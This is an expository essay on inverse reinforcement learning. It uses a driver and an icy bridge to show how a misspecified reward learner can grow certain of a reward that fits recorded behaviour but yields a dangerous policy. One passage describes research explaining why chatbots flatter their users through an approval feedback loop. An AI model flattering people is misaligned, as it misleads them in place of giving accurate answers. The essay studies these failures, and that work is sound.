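# Why the reward that best fits observed behaviour can lead to a bad policy

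## What does it mean for a reward to fit someone's behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program infers what someone wants from how they behave. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer writes a reward function, which is a rule that gives each situation and action a number for how good it is, and the program searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. But people often write reward functions that also reward behaviour they don't want. For example, a vacuum robot that earns reward for every act of cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes this example from a well-known textbook. Learning the reward from people who already behave sensibly seems to avoid this problem. Andrew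 Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000).

Many later methods choose the reward function under which the observed behaviour is most probable. This is what it means for a reward to "fit" the behaviour, and stating it exactly requires a few definitions.

### A driver whose choices go on record

In this section's example, a car records every decision its driver makes. A *state* is the situation the driver is in, such as a particular junction, speed and road surface. An *action* is something the driver can do in that state. The driver makes 99% of the recorded decisions at ordinary junctions, choosing between the main road and a side street, and the other 1% on an icy bridge, choosing between slowing down and holding speed. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance a 70%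 chance of taking the main road at a junction and a 90% chance of slowing down on the icy bridge. The *demonstrator* is the person or agent whose behaviour the learner observes, here the driver.

A reward function lets us compare policies. Each step brings some reward, and later rewards usually count for less. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. The *policy value* is the expected total of these discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9, a policy that earns 1 at every step forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and a policy that earns 0.8 at every step has a value of 8. *Regret* is the value lost, under the true reward, by following a given policy instead of the best one. If the first policy is the best possible, the second has a regret of 2.

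Each action in a state also has a value, written Q(s, a). This is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows if the driver acts as well as possible from then on. Slowing down on the bridge takes a few seconds longer, but its value also reflects the lower chance of a skid. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalise all of this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for decisions whose consequences unfold step by step.

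Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) did this with real drivers in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. The states were about 300,000 road segments, and the actions were the 900,000 possible moves from one segment to the next.

### From behaviour back to reward

A policy copied from a driver does not cover roads the driver never took. The usual reason to infer a reward instead is that the designer does not know in advance where the machine will have to act, and a reward function lets it work out a new policy for a new place (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*). In the taxi study, for example, the reward depends on features such as the number of lanes or a hard left turn, so it also applies to streets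 that no driver in the data had used.

Behaviour alone does not determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell responded by looking for a reward under which the demonstrator's policy outperforms every alternative by a margin. Ziebart and colleagues point out that when the demonstrator makes mistakes, there may be no reward that makes the recorded behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

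In an *assistance game*, a robot uses this inference to help a person. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined, the person and the robot act in the same world and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. If the person reaches for coffee every morning, the robot should learn to fetch coffee, not to want coffee itself. The robot holds a belief about the person's reward, updates it as the person acts, and chooses the actions it expects to earn the most reward given that belief.

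A wrong inference therefore leads to a wrong action, sometimes before the person can do anything about it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) analyse a toy task in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks and the person wants one of two shapes. Suppose the robot interprets every move as if the person were building alone. When the person wants a particular one of the two shapes, a robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure they want the other will finish the wrong shape, whatever the person does with the next block.

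### The Boltzmann-rational model

Nobody takes the best action every time, so the learner needs a rule for how often people miss it. The common choice is the *Boltzmann-rational model*, which assumes that the demonstrator picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b)), where the sum runs over every available action b.

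β sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses the better option. If the main road at a junction is worth 1 and the side street 0, a driver with β = 1 takes the main road with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718/3.718 = 0.731. Values of 101 and 100 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. A difference of 2 raises it to 0.881, and a difference of 5 to 0.993. As β falls towards zero, the probability of taking the better road approaches one half, and as β grows without limit, it approaches 1.

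Because β multiplies the values, raising it has the same effect on choices as making the reward larger. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point for a closely related model, in which a demonstrator who is noisier or steadier than the learner assumes looks like one with a rescaled reward. From choices alone, we cannot tell a driver who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from one who cares a little but chooses carefully.

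Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this formula as the distribution that assumes the least about someone who settles, on average, for a choice within a fixed distance of the best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) derives it instead by assuming that people perceive each option's value with a random error drawn from a particular distribution. Economists call the formula the multinomial logit model, and for choices between two options, it is the Bradley–Terry model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the formula as the standard model of human decision-making.

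The formula is a convenient model more than a well-confirmed one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that it assumes a third option never changes the relative odds of the first two. Its predictions also depend on whether it is applied to single turns or whole routes. Ziebart and colleagues consider three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. If the driver follows the formula at each turn, as in the definition above, the two routes that share a first turn get 25% each and the third gets 50%. If the formula covers whole routes at once, each gets a third.

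### Likelihood, belief and KL divergence

A *reward hypothesis* is one of the reward functions that the learner can consider. Suppose there are two. Under the first, the main road is worth 1 more than the side street, and under the second, the roads are worth the same. The driver takes the main road in seven of ten recorded choices. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the record, found by multiplying the probabilities of the separate choices. For the first hypothesis this is 0.731⁷ × 0.269³, or about 0.0022. For the second it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. Such products soon become too small to handle, so people add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The *log-likelihoods* here are −6.13 and −6.93, so the first hypothesis fits better because its log-likelihood is nearer zero.

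*Bayesian updating* uses these figures to calculate how probable each hypothesis is. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the hypotheses start out equally likely, the ten choices raise the probability of the first to only about 0.69. A hundred choices split 73 to 27 would put the odds at roughly 59,000 to one in its favour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought this procedure to reward inference and argued for keeping the full probability distribution over rewards, because quite different rewards often explain the same behaviour. Many later methods keep only the most likely reward, which Hong and colleagues say works better for large problems.

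Those hundred choices separate the hypotheses by about 11 units of log-likelihood, or 0.11 per choice. The *KL divergence* is what this per-choice figure approaches in the long run: the average log-likelihood lost per observation by predicting with one distribution when the data come from another. If the driver takes the main road with probability p and the model predicts q, then

KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

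For p = 0.731 and q = 0.5, the two terms are 0.278 and −0.167, which sum to 0.111 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only when p and q are equal. It is not symmetric, so swapping the two numbers gives 0.120. The demonstrator's distribution goes first because the demonstrator produces the data. The divergence is largest when a model nearly rules out something the demonstrator does. If a model gives a probability of 0.001 to something the driver does one time in ten, the divergence is 0.37 nats per choice.

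A record covers many states, and each contributes in proportion to how often it turns up. Averaging the divergence in this way gives the *visit-weighted KL*, for which Hong and colleagues use the name weighted policy divergence. For the driver it is

0.99 × (KL at junctions) + 0.01 × (KL on the bridge),

and with enough data the learner settles on the hypothesis that makes this number smallest. Nothing in the sum refers to what a mistake on the bridge would cost.

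In the taxi study, the whole-route model gave the drivers' routes an average log-probability of −6.85, against −7.91 for the turn-by-turn model. That gap of 1.06 nats makes a typical route nearly three times as probable under the whole-route model. The models differed much less when Ziebart and colleagues measured how much of each model's single most likely route matched the road actually driven. The match was 78.79% for the whole-route model and 77.30% for the turn-by-turn model.

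### When no hypothesis is right

So far we have assumed that one of the hypotheses, together with the Boltzmann formula, could have produced the record. When none could, the model is *misspecified*. This can happen because the true reward is missing from the list, or because the learner's assumption about how people choose is wrong.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the reward a person wants is missing from the robot's hypotheses. A household robot arm carries cups, and the person keeps pushing it down because they want the cups close to the table, but none of the hypotheses has a term for distance to the table. Bayesian updating cannot reveal the omission, because it compares the hypotheses only with each other and their probabilities must sum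 to one even if all of them are wrong.

The same problem arises with taxi drivers. The 22 features in the 2008 reward cover road type, speed, lanes and turns, but not weather. In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same group asked 21 students which route they would take between two familiar points in six conditions, one of them just after snowfall. Only six chose the same route every time. The 22 features cannot express the preference of a driver who avoids a bridge only when it is icy. Even with a richer list of features, a missing one may go unnoticed. Bobu and colleagues concede that a wrong hypothesis may then explain the person's behaviour well enough for the mismatch to look like slight noise.

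If the model of how people choose is wrong, another reward can fit someone's behaviour better than the true one, even when the true one is among the candidates. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on learning human values, describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes people know everything relevant will infer that this person wanted a walk. They also tried to infer the preferences of a simulated worker, Alice, who has nine days for a tedious task and leaves it to the last day. After six days of delay, a model that treated Alice as optimal apart from random noise gave a very high probability that she did not care about the task. A model that allowed for a human tendency to overweight the present never produced that result.

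How well a reward fits someone's behaviour depends on what they could see as much as on how they reason. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that medical records may omit something the doctor knew, which makes a good decision look like a poor one. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates drivers with limited attention in a driving task with ice patches and traffic cones. A standard learner assumes that the drivers notice everything, so it explains their steering by fitting an extra reward, positive or negative, for driving over ice, along with settings for how randomly they choose and how much they discount the future. Similarly, a driver who holds speed on the icy bridge may not mind the risk or may not have seen the ice, and the record looks the same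 either way.

Better models of people reduce this kind of error, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls behavioural misspecification. Skalse and Abate do not expect anyone to eliminate it, except perhaps in narrow domains. That seems right, if only because people change their behaviour when they know a machine is learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a person who wants to be understood may do better with a less efficient but more instructive demonstration, which violates the learner's assumption about how people behave.

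### Predicting the driver and driving well

The visit-weighted KL measures how well an inferred reward predicts the demonstrator, and fresh recordings of the same driver are enough to tell which of two rewards predicts better. How good a policy a machine gets by optimising the inferred reward is a separate question, measured by the regret. The regret depends on the true reward, which nobody observes.

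Ramachandran and Amir generated the true rewards in their experiments, so they could measure regret. They reported it separately from the distance between the inferred and true rewards. Anyone who hands an inferred reward to a self-driving car has to care about regret, but a researcher studying animal behaviour may care only about prediction or about the reward itself.

A wrong reward can still lead to a good policy. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's even though it may never recover the expert's reward. But the definitions also allow a reward that predicts the driver's recorded choices almost perfectly, yet causes a machine optimising it to drive the car across the icy bridge at full speed.

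## Which reward does the learner settle on when the true one is missing?

If the true reward is not among the learner's hypotheses, more data makes the learner increasingly certain of one of the wrong rewards. Statisticians worked out in the 1960s which one it will be. When we apply their result to a learner observing a driver's decisions, the reward it settles on depends on where the driver spends time.

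### When every hypothesis is wrong

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, asked what Bayesian updating does in the long run if none of the hypotheses is true. Under certain conditions, all the probability ends up on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution that generates the data, among those the prior doesn't exclude. Berk called this set the *asymptotic carrier*. If it contains only one hypothesis, that hypothesis's probability tends to 1.

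This happens because small differences add up. Each observation changes the gap between two hypotheses' log-likelihoods, and by the law of large numbers the average change approaches the difference between their KL divergences. After n observations, the odds of hypothesis A over hypothesis B are therefore roughly

prior odds × exp(n × [KL of B − KL of A]).

The prior odds stay fixed while the exponential keeps growing or shrinking, so even a tiny difference in KL divergence eventually determines which hypothesis the learner favours. With enough data, a hypothesis that loses 2.00 nats per observation beats one that loses 2.01, even though both fit the data poorly.

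Berk's proof requires independent observations and fairly strong restrictions on the hypotheses. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) reached the same conclusion for much richer models, under conditions on the model's complexity and on how much prior probability lies near the best hypotheses.

A similar result holds for learners that keep only the most likely reward. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) builds on work by Berk and the statistician Peter Huber to show when the most likely parameter value converges to the one with the smallest KL divergence, called the *pseudo-true* value. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (Fortunati, Gini and colleagues, 2017), a review for engineers, explains the main conditions. The observations must be independent draws from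 one distribution. There must be a single best-fitting value, inside the permitted range and not at its edge, and the expected log-likelihood must fall away from it in every direction. The estimate then scatters around the pseudo-true value, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations.

In one of their examples, an engineer estimates the variance of some normally distributed measurements and wrongly assumes that their mean is zero. If the mean is really 3 and the variance 4, the estimate converges to 4 + 3² = 13 as measurements accumulate. In another example, the engineer overlooks correlations in the data and still gets the right answer for the signal's power. A wrong model can therefore answer a particular question correctly, but convergence doesn't guarantee that it will. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) notes that a statistician can correct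 margins of error for misspecification and still be estimating something other than what the analyst wanted to know. White also devised tests that can detect a misspecified model from the data. For a reward learner, such a test could indicate that no reward on the list is right, but it would not supply the missing one.

A driver's decisions are not independent, since each turn determines the next junction. White and Domowitz (1982) addressed this problem for maximum likelihood in *Misspecified models with dependent observations*. For Bayesian updating, Shalizi (2009) replaced independence with a weaker condition in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*. As the record grows, the average gap per step between the log-likelihood of the truth and that of each hypothesis must converge. The probability of every hypothesis with a larger limiting gap than the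 best one then falls exponentially.

Shalizi's running example is a random sequence of zeros and ones in which the ones come only in blocks of even length. Each hypothesis is a model that uses a fixed number of past steps. All of them are wrong, because in a long enough block those steps don't show whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Shalizi also needs conditions to stop the prior from favouring hypotheses that do well for a long time before they fail, and concedes that one of these conditions is awkward to check. A short list of rewards removes this difficulty, but the driver's habits must still be stable enough for the share of decisions in each state to settle.

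### From a recorded trip to the visit-weighted KL

To apply these results, we need the KL divergence between the driver's real trips and the trips that a reward hypothesis predicts. A recorded trip, or *trajectory*, is a sequence of states and actions: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. Let πD(a | s) be the probability that the driver takes action a in state s, and let πH(a | s) be the probability that the Boltzmann formula gives under hypothesis H. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This last part, the *dynamics*, covers such things as how easily a car skids on ice. Under hypothesis H, the probability of the whole trip is

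P(s₀) × πH(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × πH(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The true probability has the same form, with πD in place of πH. When we divide the true probability by the predicted one, the starting state and all the dynamics terms cancel, because ice is equally slippery whatever the driver wants. Taking logarithms leaves a sum over the decisions:

ln [P(trip | driver) / P(trip | H)] = Σₜ ln [πD(aₜ | sₜ) / πH(aₜ | sₜ)].

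Now we average over many trips and group the terms by state. Whenever the driver is in state s, action a comes up with probability πD(a | s), so each visit to s contributes on average

Σₐ πD(a | s) × ln [πD(a | s) / πH(a | s)].

This is the KL divergence between driver and model in that state. If d(s) is the share of all decisions that the driver makes in state s, the average loss per decision is

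K(H) = Σₛ d(s) × KL(πD(· | s) ‖ πH(· | s)),

which is the visit-weighted KL. Hong and colleagues use discounted visit frequencies, which give more weight to states early in a trip, but the sum has the same form.

The dynamics still affect the sum through d(s), because they help determine which states the driver reaches, and through πH, because the learner uses them to calculate the value of each action. The sum does not otherwise depend on how bad the consequences of a mistake would be.

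### Two wrong rewards for the driver

Suppose the driver from the previous section, who makes 99% of recorded decisions at ordinary junctions and 1% on an icy bridge, follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Under the driver's true reward, taking the main road is worth 1 more than taking the side street, and slowing down on the bridge is worth 5 more than holding speed.

The learner's list contains only two rewards, both wrong. H1 is exactly right at junctions but reverses the true preference on the bridge, making holding speed worth 1 more than slowing down. H2 is exactly right on the bridge, but at junctions it makes the main road worth only 0.5 more than the side street.

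| | True reward | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of main road minus side street | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probability of main road | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| Value of slowing down minus holding speed | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| Probability of slowing down | 0.993 | 0.269 | 0.993 |
| KL at junctions (nats) | 0 | 0 | 0.0263 |
| KL on the bridge (nats) | 0 | 1.2664 | 0 |
| Visit-weighted KL (nats) | 0 | 0.0127 | 0.0261 |

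For H1, the divergence on the bridge is 0.993 × ln(0.993/0.269) + 0.007 × ln(0.007/0.731), which comes to about 1.27 nats. That is about 48 times what H2 loses at a junction. But the driver makes 99 junction decisions for every one on the bridge, so the small error costs more in total:

- H1: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1.2664 = 0.0127
- H2: 0.99 × 0.0263 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.0261

H1 fits best, by an average of about 0.0134 nats per decision, or 13.4 nats over 1,000 decisions. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, that lead makes the odds roughly 670,000 to 1 in favour of H1, the reward under which the driver prefers not to slow down on ice. A machine that optimises H1 will not slow down on the bridge.

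H1's lead over H2 varies from record to record. If we treat the decisions as independent, its standard deviation after 1,000 decisions is about 8 nats, so H2 would still be ahead in about one record in twenty. After 10,000 decisions, the average lead is 134 nats and the standard deviation is 26, so H2 is almost never ahead. A strong prior in favour of H2 only delays this result. Prior odds of 1,000 to 1 give H2 an initial lead of 6.9 nats, which H1 makes up in about 515 decisions on average.

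A change of route does help. If the bridge accounts for a share w of the decisions, the two hypotheses fit equally well when

w × 1.2664 = (1 − w) × 0.0263,

which gives w ≈ 0.0204. Once the bridge makes up more than about 2.04% of decisions, or one in 49, H2 becomes the best-fitting reward. At 3%, a typical record of 1,000 decisions favours H2 by about 250,000 to 1. The driver wants the same things in both cases and behaves in the same way at every junction and on every bridge. A commuter who lives across the river and one who lives in town can have identical preferences, and the learner will become almost certain of opposite conclusions about how they feel about ice.

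### When the weights stop mattering

This sensitivity to the route disappears if the true reward is among the candidates. Its KL divergence is zero in every state, so its weighted sum is zero. KL divergence is never negative, so another hypothesis can tie with it only if its own divergence is zero in every state with positive weight. The learner therefore eventually settles on the true reward over H1 and H2, whether the bridge makes up half of the decisions or one in ten thousand.

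With a correct model, the weights affect only how long the learner takes to find the true reward. When the bridge accounts for 1% of decisions, the learner needs about 360 decisions on average to favour the true reward over H1 by 100 to 1. At 0.1%, it needs about 3,600. Someone who is confident that the list includes the true reward can reasonably expect more data to make up for an unrepresentative record. But if the list omits the true reward, the same record can leave the learner with the wrong one however much data it gets.

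A weight of exactly zero is a problem even when the model is correct. Suppose the car records the driver only in summer, when the bridge has no ice. H1 then predicts the driver's behaviour in every recorded situation exactly as well as the true reward does, so the odds between them always stay at their prior value. Hong and colleagues exclude such ties by assuming that a single reward fits best.

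*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* traces exact ties of this kind to two sources. One is a change to the reward in states that nobody can reach during the demonstrations, such as the icy bridge in summer. The other is *potential shaping*, which gives each state a number, its potential, and adds to each move's reward the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. This shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. Shaping also leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, so it does no harm to someone who wants a good policy. The tie over the icy bridge is dangerous because it includes rewards that make opposite actions optimal there.

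Rewards that predict different behaviour can also tie if they are wrong by equal amounts. If the bridge made up exactly 2.04% of decisions, H1 and H2 would lose the same amount on average. But after 10,000 decisions, chance alone would give their log odds a standard deviation of about 29 nats, so the learner would usually be almost certain of one reward, and luck would determine which. Berk gave an example of this general problem, in which the probability never settles among the best-fitting hypotheses. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) later gave conditions under which it does settle on one.

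When a model has a continuous range of parameters, Bayesian updating may favour some values over others that fit the data equally well. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) describes a worker whose career has stalled. Either the worker has no ability, so circumstances make no difference, or the worker has some ability and circumstances cancel it out exactly. Both explanations fit the record perfectly, but the first requires one coincidence and the second requires two. More of the parameter values near the first explanation fit almost as well, so Bayesian updating settles on it under any smooth prior that gives every possibility some weight. This doesn't help with the bridge in summer, because every value for slowing down on ice fits the summer record equally well. If the prior treats the bridge and the junctions as unrelated, the learner's belief about the bridge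 stays as it was at the start.

### When the machine's own actions change the record

So far, the driver alone has determined which situations appear in the record. In the active method of *Inferring Transferable Rewards*, the learner chooses the conditions for each expert demonstration, such as the state of the road in a driving simulator. The learner first works through all the available conditions in turn, then asks for demonstrations under whichever one it expects to add the most information about the reward. In the paper's experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that worked equally well across conditions. Choosing the conditions makes learning faster if the model is right, but it can also change which reward the learner infers if the model is wrong. For example, a learner that staged half of the driver's decisions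 on the icy bridge would settle on H2.

In an assistance game, where a robot helps a person while inferring what they want, the robot affects the record of the person's behaviour even if nobody intends it to. A car that plans the route determines how often its driver faces the bridge, and one that takes over the steering on ice removes the driver's bridge decisions from the record. The weights in the visit-weighted KL therefore depend partly on the robot's actions. The robot chooses those actions using the reward it has inferred, and the resulting weights affect which reward it infers next.

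Economists call a point where such a loop can settle a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define it by two conditions on a strategy and a belief. The strategy must be the best one given the belief. The belief must give probability only to hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence, weighted by how often each situation and action comes up under that same strategy. An ordinary Nash equilibrium has a stricter second condition, that the belief is correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium exists if the number of options is finite, although the agent may have to choose at random between actions.

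In one of their examples, a monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10. True average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. The monopolist believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but considers only lines that are too flat to pass through both points. If the monopolist always charges 2, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for revenue of 100, so switching looks worthwhile. If the monopolist always charges 10, the best-fitting lines make the low price look better. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other, and believes the two prices are equally profitable.

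The driver's car can end up in the same position. Suppose it can choose between routes where the bridge makes up 1% of decisions and routes where it makes up 3%. Under H1 there is no reason to slow down on ice, so the bridge looks quick and the car picks the 3% routes. H2 fits better there, and under H2 the bridge looks slow, so the car returns to the 1% routes, where H1 fits better. In equilibrium, the car uses the 3% routes about 52% of the time, which keeps the bridge at 2.04% of decisions, and it believes in a mixture of H1 and H2 that makes the two sets of routes look equally good. A car that always acts on its latest belief may instead keep switching. Jin credits Nyarko with showing, in 1991, that a learner with a misspecified model can cycle like this forever.

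Esponda and Pouzo also show that if behaviour settles, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Their proof covers the same decision repeated many times, but in driving each action changes the next situation. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015) extends the idea to such problems, with each state weighted by the share of time that the agent's own strategy leads it to spend there. In one example, a worker does not realise that layoffs are more common when jobs are scarce, and so becomes too pessimistic about finding another job and accepts wages that are too low. However, if an agent cares enough about the future, the equilibrium describes its long-run behaviour only if the agent also believes that it has nothing left to learn.

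*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same framework to explain why chatbots flatter their users. A model that cannot distinguish approval from accuracy receives approval when it agrees with people, and this feedback supports the belief that agreeing was right. The theory treats the chatbot as a Bayesian learner that always picks its best response, which greatly simplifies how language models are trained. This feedback loop doesn't depend on that simplification and is easy to reproduce with the driver.

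Suppose the car crosses the bridge by itself when it rates H1 as more likely, because under H1 there is no reason to be careful, and hands control to the driver when it rates H2 as more likely. If the car starts out favouring H1, it records the driver's decisions only at junctions, where H1 fits perfectly and H2 fits worse by 0.0263 nats per decision. The probability it assigns to H1 therefore rises with every trip, while it keeps crossing the ice at full speed. The driver can interrupt this by taking the wheel and slowing down, which adds a bridge decision to the record, but these interventions would have to make up about 2% of all recorded decisions to make H2 the better fit.

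## How can the better fit give the worse policy?

H1 fits the driver's record better than H2, the other reward on the learner's list, but a machine that optimises H1 will not slow down on the icy bridge. H2 fits worse but leads to a policy with no regret. It halves the advantage of the main road over the side street but still ranks the main road higher, so a machine that optimises H2 takes the main road at every junction and slows down on every bridge.

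This can happen because fit and regret are different sums. The visit-weighted KL adds up prediction errors, and each state counts according to how often the driver is in it. Regret adds up lost value, and each state counts according to how often the machine is in it. To derive this, let V*(s) be the value of acting as well as possible from state s onwards. Taking action a in state s loses V*(s) − Q(s, a), which is zero for the best action. Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the average V* of the next state, the discounted losses along a trip are, on average,

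[V*(s₀) − r₀ − γV*(s₁)] + γ[V*(s₁) − r₁ − γV*(s₂)] + …

Every V* after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains is V*(s₀) minus the discounted rewards that the machine collected, and the average of this is the regret. Grouping the losses by state and averaging over decisions gives

regret per decision = Σₛ m(s) × L(s),

where m(s) is the share of the machine's decisions that it makes in state s, and L(s) is the value it loses there per decision. The visit-weighted KL has the driver's share d(s) in place of m(s), and the KL divergence in place of L(s). Either difference can separate the best-fitting reward from the best policy.

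### When the machine faces the bridge more often

The table gives the average loss for each policy when the icy bridge makes up 1%, 10% or all of the decisions.

| Policy | Loss at a junction | Loss on the bridge | Average, 1% bridge | Average, 10% bridge | Average, all bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimise H1 | 0 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Optimise H2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The driver | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

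On the driver's own mix of situations, a machine that optimises H1 achieves a higher average value than the driver. The driver follows the Boltzmann formula and takes the side street 27% of the time, losing 1 each time. The machine never makes that mistake, and it meets the bridge too rarely for its losses there to outweigh the gain. Its advantage disappears once the bridge makes up about 5.1% of decisions. If the owner uses the car only as a shuttle across the bridge, the machine loses 5 per decision, while the driver would lose 0.03.

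*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of a change in conditions: a machine learns from drivers on a closed test track and then drives on city streets. The paper's guarantees for a method that learns from both environments together require the original data to cover the situations that the new policy will meet. One condition limits the ratio between how often the new policy is in a situation and how often that situation appears in the data. The shuttle is in its situation 100% of the time, and that situation makes up 1% of the data, so the ratio is 100. The error bounds loosen as this ratio grows.

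Even a learner with a correct model faces this problem. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, errors in the inferred reward do the most damage in new environments that depend on aspects of the reward the demonstrations reveal little about. In one of the paper's experiments on small random environments, the learner received 100 demonstrations, and the researchers tested the inferred reward in 1,000 new environments. The worst loss averaged 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from a single environment and 0.03 when they came from ten environments in turn.

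Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct an example in which the learner infers the exact negative of the true reward. The example has two states, only one of which earns a reward. The learner observes an expert in each of two environments where actions barely affect which state comes next, so the experts choose almost at random. The negated reward also predicts almost random choices, and both experts are close to optimal under it. In a third environment, the action taken in the rewarding state determines whether the agent stays there. An agent that optimises the negated reward leaves whenever it can, apart from some deliberate randomness, and loses about 4.81 in value. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from one expert transfers to environments that are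 similar enough to the original. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for larger changes, many models of behaviour give no guarantee that the learned reward will lead to the right policy.

### Why the record contains so little of what matters

The driver's record contains few icy bridges partly because the driver dislikes crossing them. Suppose the driver can choose between the bridge and a tunnel, and the tunnel is worth Δ more. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the odds of choosing the bridge are e^(−Δ) to 1. The driver crosses the bridge on 12% of trips when Δ = 2, 0.67% when Δ = 5, and about one trip in 22,000 when Δ = 10. H1's error still reduces its fit by 1.27 nats per crossing, but at one crossing in 22,000 trips that averages less than 0.0001 nats per trip. So the more the driver dislikes a place, the less a mistake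 about how to behave there affects the fit.

Demonstrators may also leave their failures out of the record. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, note that experts usually demonstrate only successes, since a failure could mean a crashed vehicle. They tested the effect on an 8-by-8 grid with a goal area and some unsafe cells, where one move in five goes in a random direction. The expert enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps 24.6% of the time. Zhou and Li gave an apprenticeship-learning algorithm 10,000 demonstrations, all of which reached the goal without touching an unsafe cell. The inferred reward was high at the goal but didn't distinguish unsafe cells from ordinary ones, and the resulting policy entered unsafe cells 82.6% of the time.

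The algorithm in this experiment matches average features of the expert's trips instead of maximising likelihood, so its result doesn't carry over directly to H1. The result also depends on how the demonstrations were selected, because an unselected set of 10,000 would have included about 2,460 visits to unsafe cells. But a company that trains a car on recordings from its safest drivers makes much the same selection. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) reports a similar problem with methods that ask a user to label the states an agent has visited. In a simulated navigation task, the agents rarely visited unsafe states during training, so these methods did not learn to recognise them, and the agents often crashed when deployed.

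### Why an optimiser seeks out the errors

So far, the machine has encountered the bridge more often only because someone sent it there, but it may also choose the bridge because the inferred reward overvalues it. Suppose a tunnel opens after the recording ends, so the record contains no choices between the tunnel and the bridge. Under the true reward, the tunnel is worth 0.5 more than a careful crossing of the bridge, and a full-speed crossing is worth 5 less than a careful one. Suppose H1 gives the correct values for the tunnel and a careful crossing, but makes a full-speed crossing worth 1 more than a careful one. Under H1, a full-speed crossing is then worth 0.5 more than the tunnel, so the machine crosses the bridge at full speed on every trip. Each trip earns 5.5 less true reward than taking the tunnel, with 0.5 lost by choosing the bridge and 5 by not slowing down.

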